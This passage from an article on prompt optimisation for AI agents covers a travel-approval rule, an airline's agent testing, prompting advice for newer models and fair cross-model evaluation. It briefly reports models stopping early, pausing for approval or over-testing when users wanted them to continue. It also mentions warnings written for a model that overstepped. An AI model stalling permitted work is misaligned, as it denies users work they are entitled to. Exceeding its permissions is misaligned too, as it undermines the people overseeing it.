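In Microsoft's example of a successful run, an agent had approved a $4,800 trip without checking the budget. The optimiser added a rule that sends trips above $3,000 to a vice-president, and the agent then handled the case correctly. The rule is company policy, so the agent clearly improved because the prompt gave it new knowledge. Microsoft requires human approval because, it acknowledges, some fixes pass the evaluation but make the agent worse on inputs outside it.

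In a customer account, the airline Gulf Air describes how its team generated about 10,000 candidate questions about its operations and tested its agents on selected questions, usually in batches of 100. The team read the traces, changed both instructions and code, and put two agents into service on 9 November 2026. Gulf Air reports being more confident in its agents, but it gives no before-and-after scores or comparison with ordinary testing, so it is unclear how much the prompt changes contributed.

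### Do newer models leave less headroom?

OpenAI's advice for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, includes removing instructions. *Using GPT-6* describes the model as better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to their contents. GPT-6 Astra may stop work early if a skill document is unclear or conflicts with the user's request, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these documents.

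In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher gives three examples of prompt instructions that can cause problems. Earlier models needed encouragement to run tests, but the same instruction now leads to unnecessary testing. Requiring the model to read many documents before every edit wastes effort when the edit is only a spelling correction. Strong warnings to ask permission, written for a model that overstepped, may make GPT-6 Astra stop when the user would have wanted it to continue.

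A newer model may need less prompting and still have more headroom, because headroom depends on the starting prompt as well as the model. Suppose an old model scores 60 with a company's prompt and could reach 70 with the best one. A new model could reach 85, but it scores 65 with the old prompt, which makes it pause for approval. The headroom has doubled from 10 points to 20, and deleting a few lines might gain most of those 20 points. OpenAI's guide also suggests adding a good deal of new text on taking initiative, delegating work and limiting tests. Neither OpenAI nor Provencher gives measurements, so the advice is a reasonable hypothesis to test on one's own tasks.

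In experiments with recent models, prompt optimisation helped on some tasks but not others. No optimiser improved GPT-5.6 Luna's average score on chess puzzles, and GEPA found nothing better than a one-line prompt for Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA. But GPT-5.4 cited sources better after optimisation, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved greatly on the poem task.

The type of task seems to explain these results better than the model's age. Prompt optimisation has little room to improve scores when the question contains everything the model needs, or when the model's score is already close to perfect. There is more to gain when success depends on unstated rules, on how a long job is organised or on stopping at the right point. A direct test would be to run the same prompt search on successive versions of one model family, using the same tasks and both old and new starting prompts.

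### One prompt for all models, or equal effort for each?

Anyone who compares models must decide whether to give them all the same prompt or to optimise a prompt for each. The choice can change the result. In the chess study, an optimised prompt moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from third place to first.

Using the same prompt for every model takes little effort, is easy to reproduce and prevents an evaluator from working harder on a favoured model. It also keeps the reflection model's knowledge from affecting the comparison. If the prompt is plain, the score resembles what an ordinary user would get. When each model gets its own prompt search, part of any difference in scores comes from luck in the search. The gains from Lumer and colleagues' three runs on one target model differed by up to 0.05, so two equally good models given one search each could score about that far apart.

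The case for putting equal effort into optimising each model's prompt is that no wording is neutral. Provencher warns that guidance which helps OpenAI's smaller Sol and Luna models may hold GPT-6 Astra back, and in the chess study, models performed worse with prompts written for other models. A common prompt therefore favours whichever model it suits, often the one its author was using. In Foundry, developers can compare several models using an agent's existing prompt, which probably gives the current model an advantage. Companies that build products will adjust the prompt for the model they choose, so scores after optimisation are closer to the performance they will get.

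However, equal effort is hard to define. If every model gets the same number of rollouts, the search costs far more for a model that writes 8,000 tokens per answer than for one that writes 12. If every model gets the same budget, the more expensive model gets a shorter search. Equal effort also doesn't guarantee equally good elicitation, because the same optimiser can work on one model and fail on another, as in the chess study.

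The Frontier Model Forum's two conditions, proper elicitation and consistent protocols, are compatible if the protocol fixes how prompts are optimised but lets their wording vary between models. Every model would get the same optimisers, budget, reflection model and split between optimisation and test tasks, with several runs for each. The evaluator could also try each model's best prompt on all the others, as long as the test tasks were not used to choose the final prompt. Publishing each model's score with a common prompt next to its score with an optimised one would show how much of a model's lead depended on the optimisation.

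Fairness between models matters much less when deciding whether one model has crossed a danger threshold. METR's guidelines tell evaluators to use whichever version of the agent performs best. If a model crosses the threshold only after ten times the effort spent on other models, the ability is still available to anyone willing to make the same effort.
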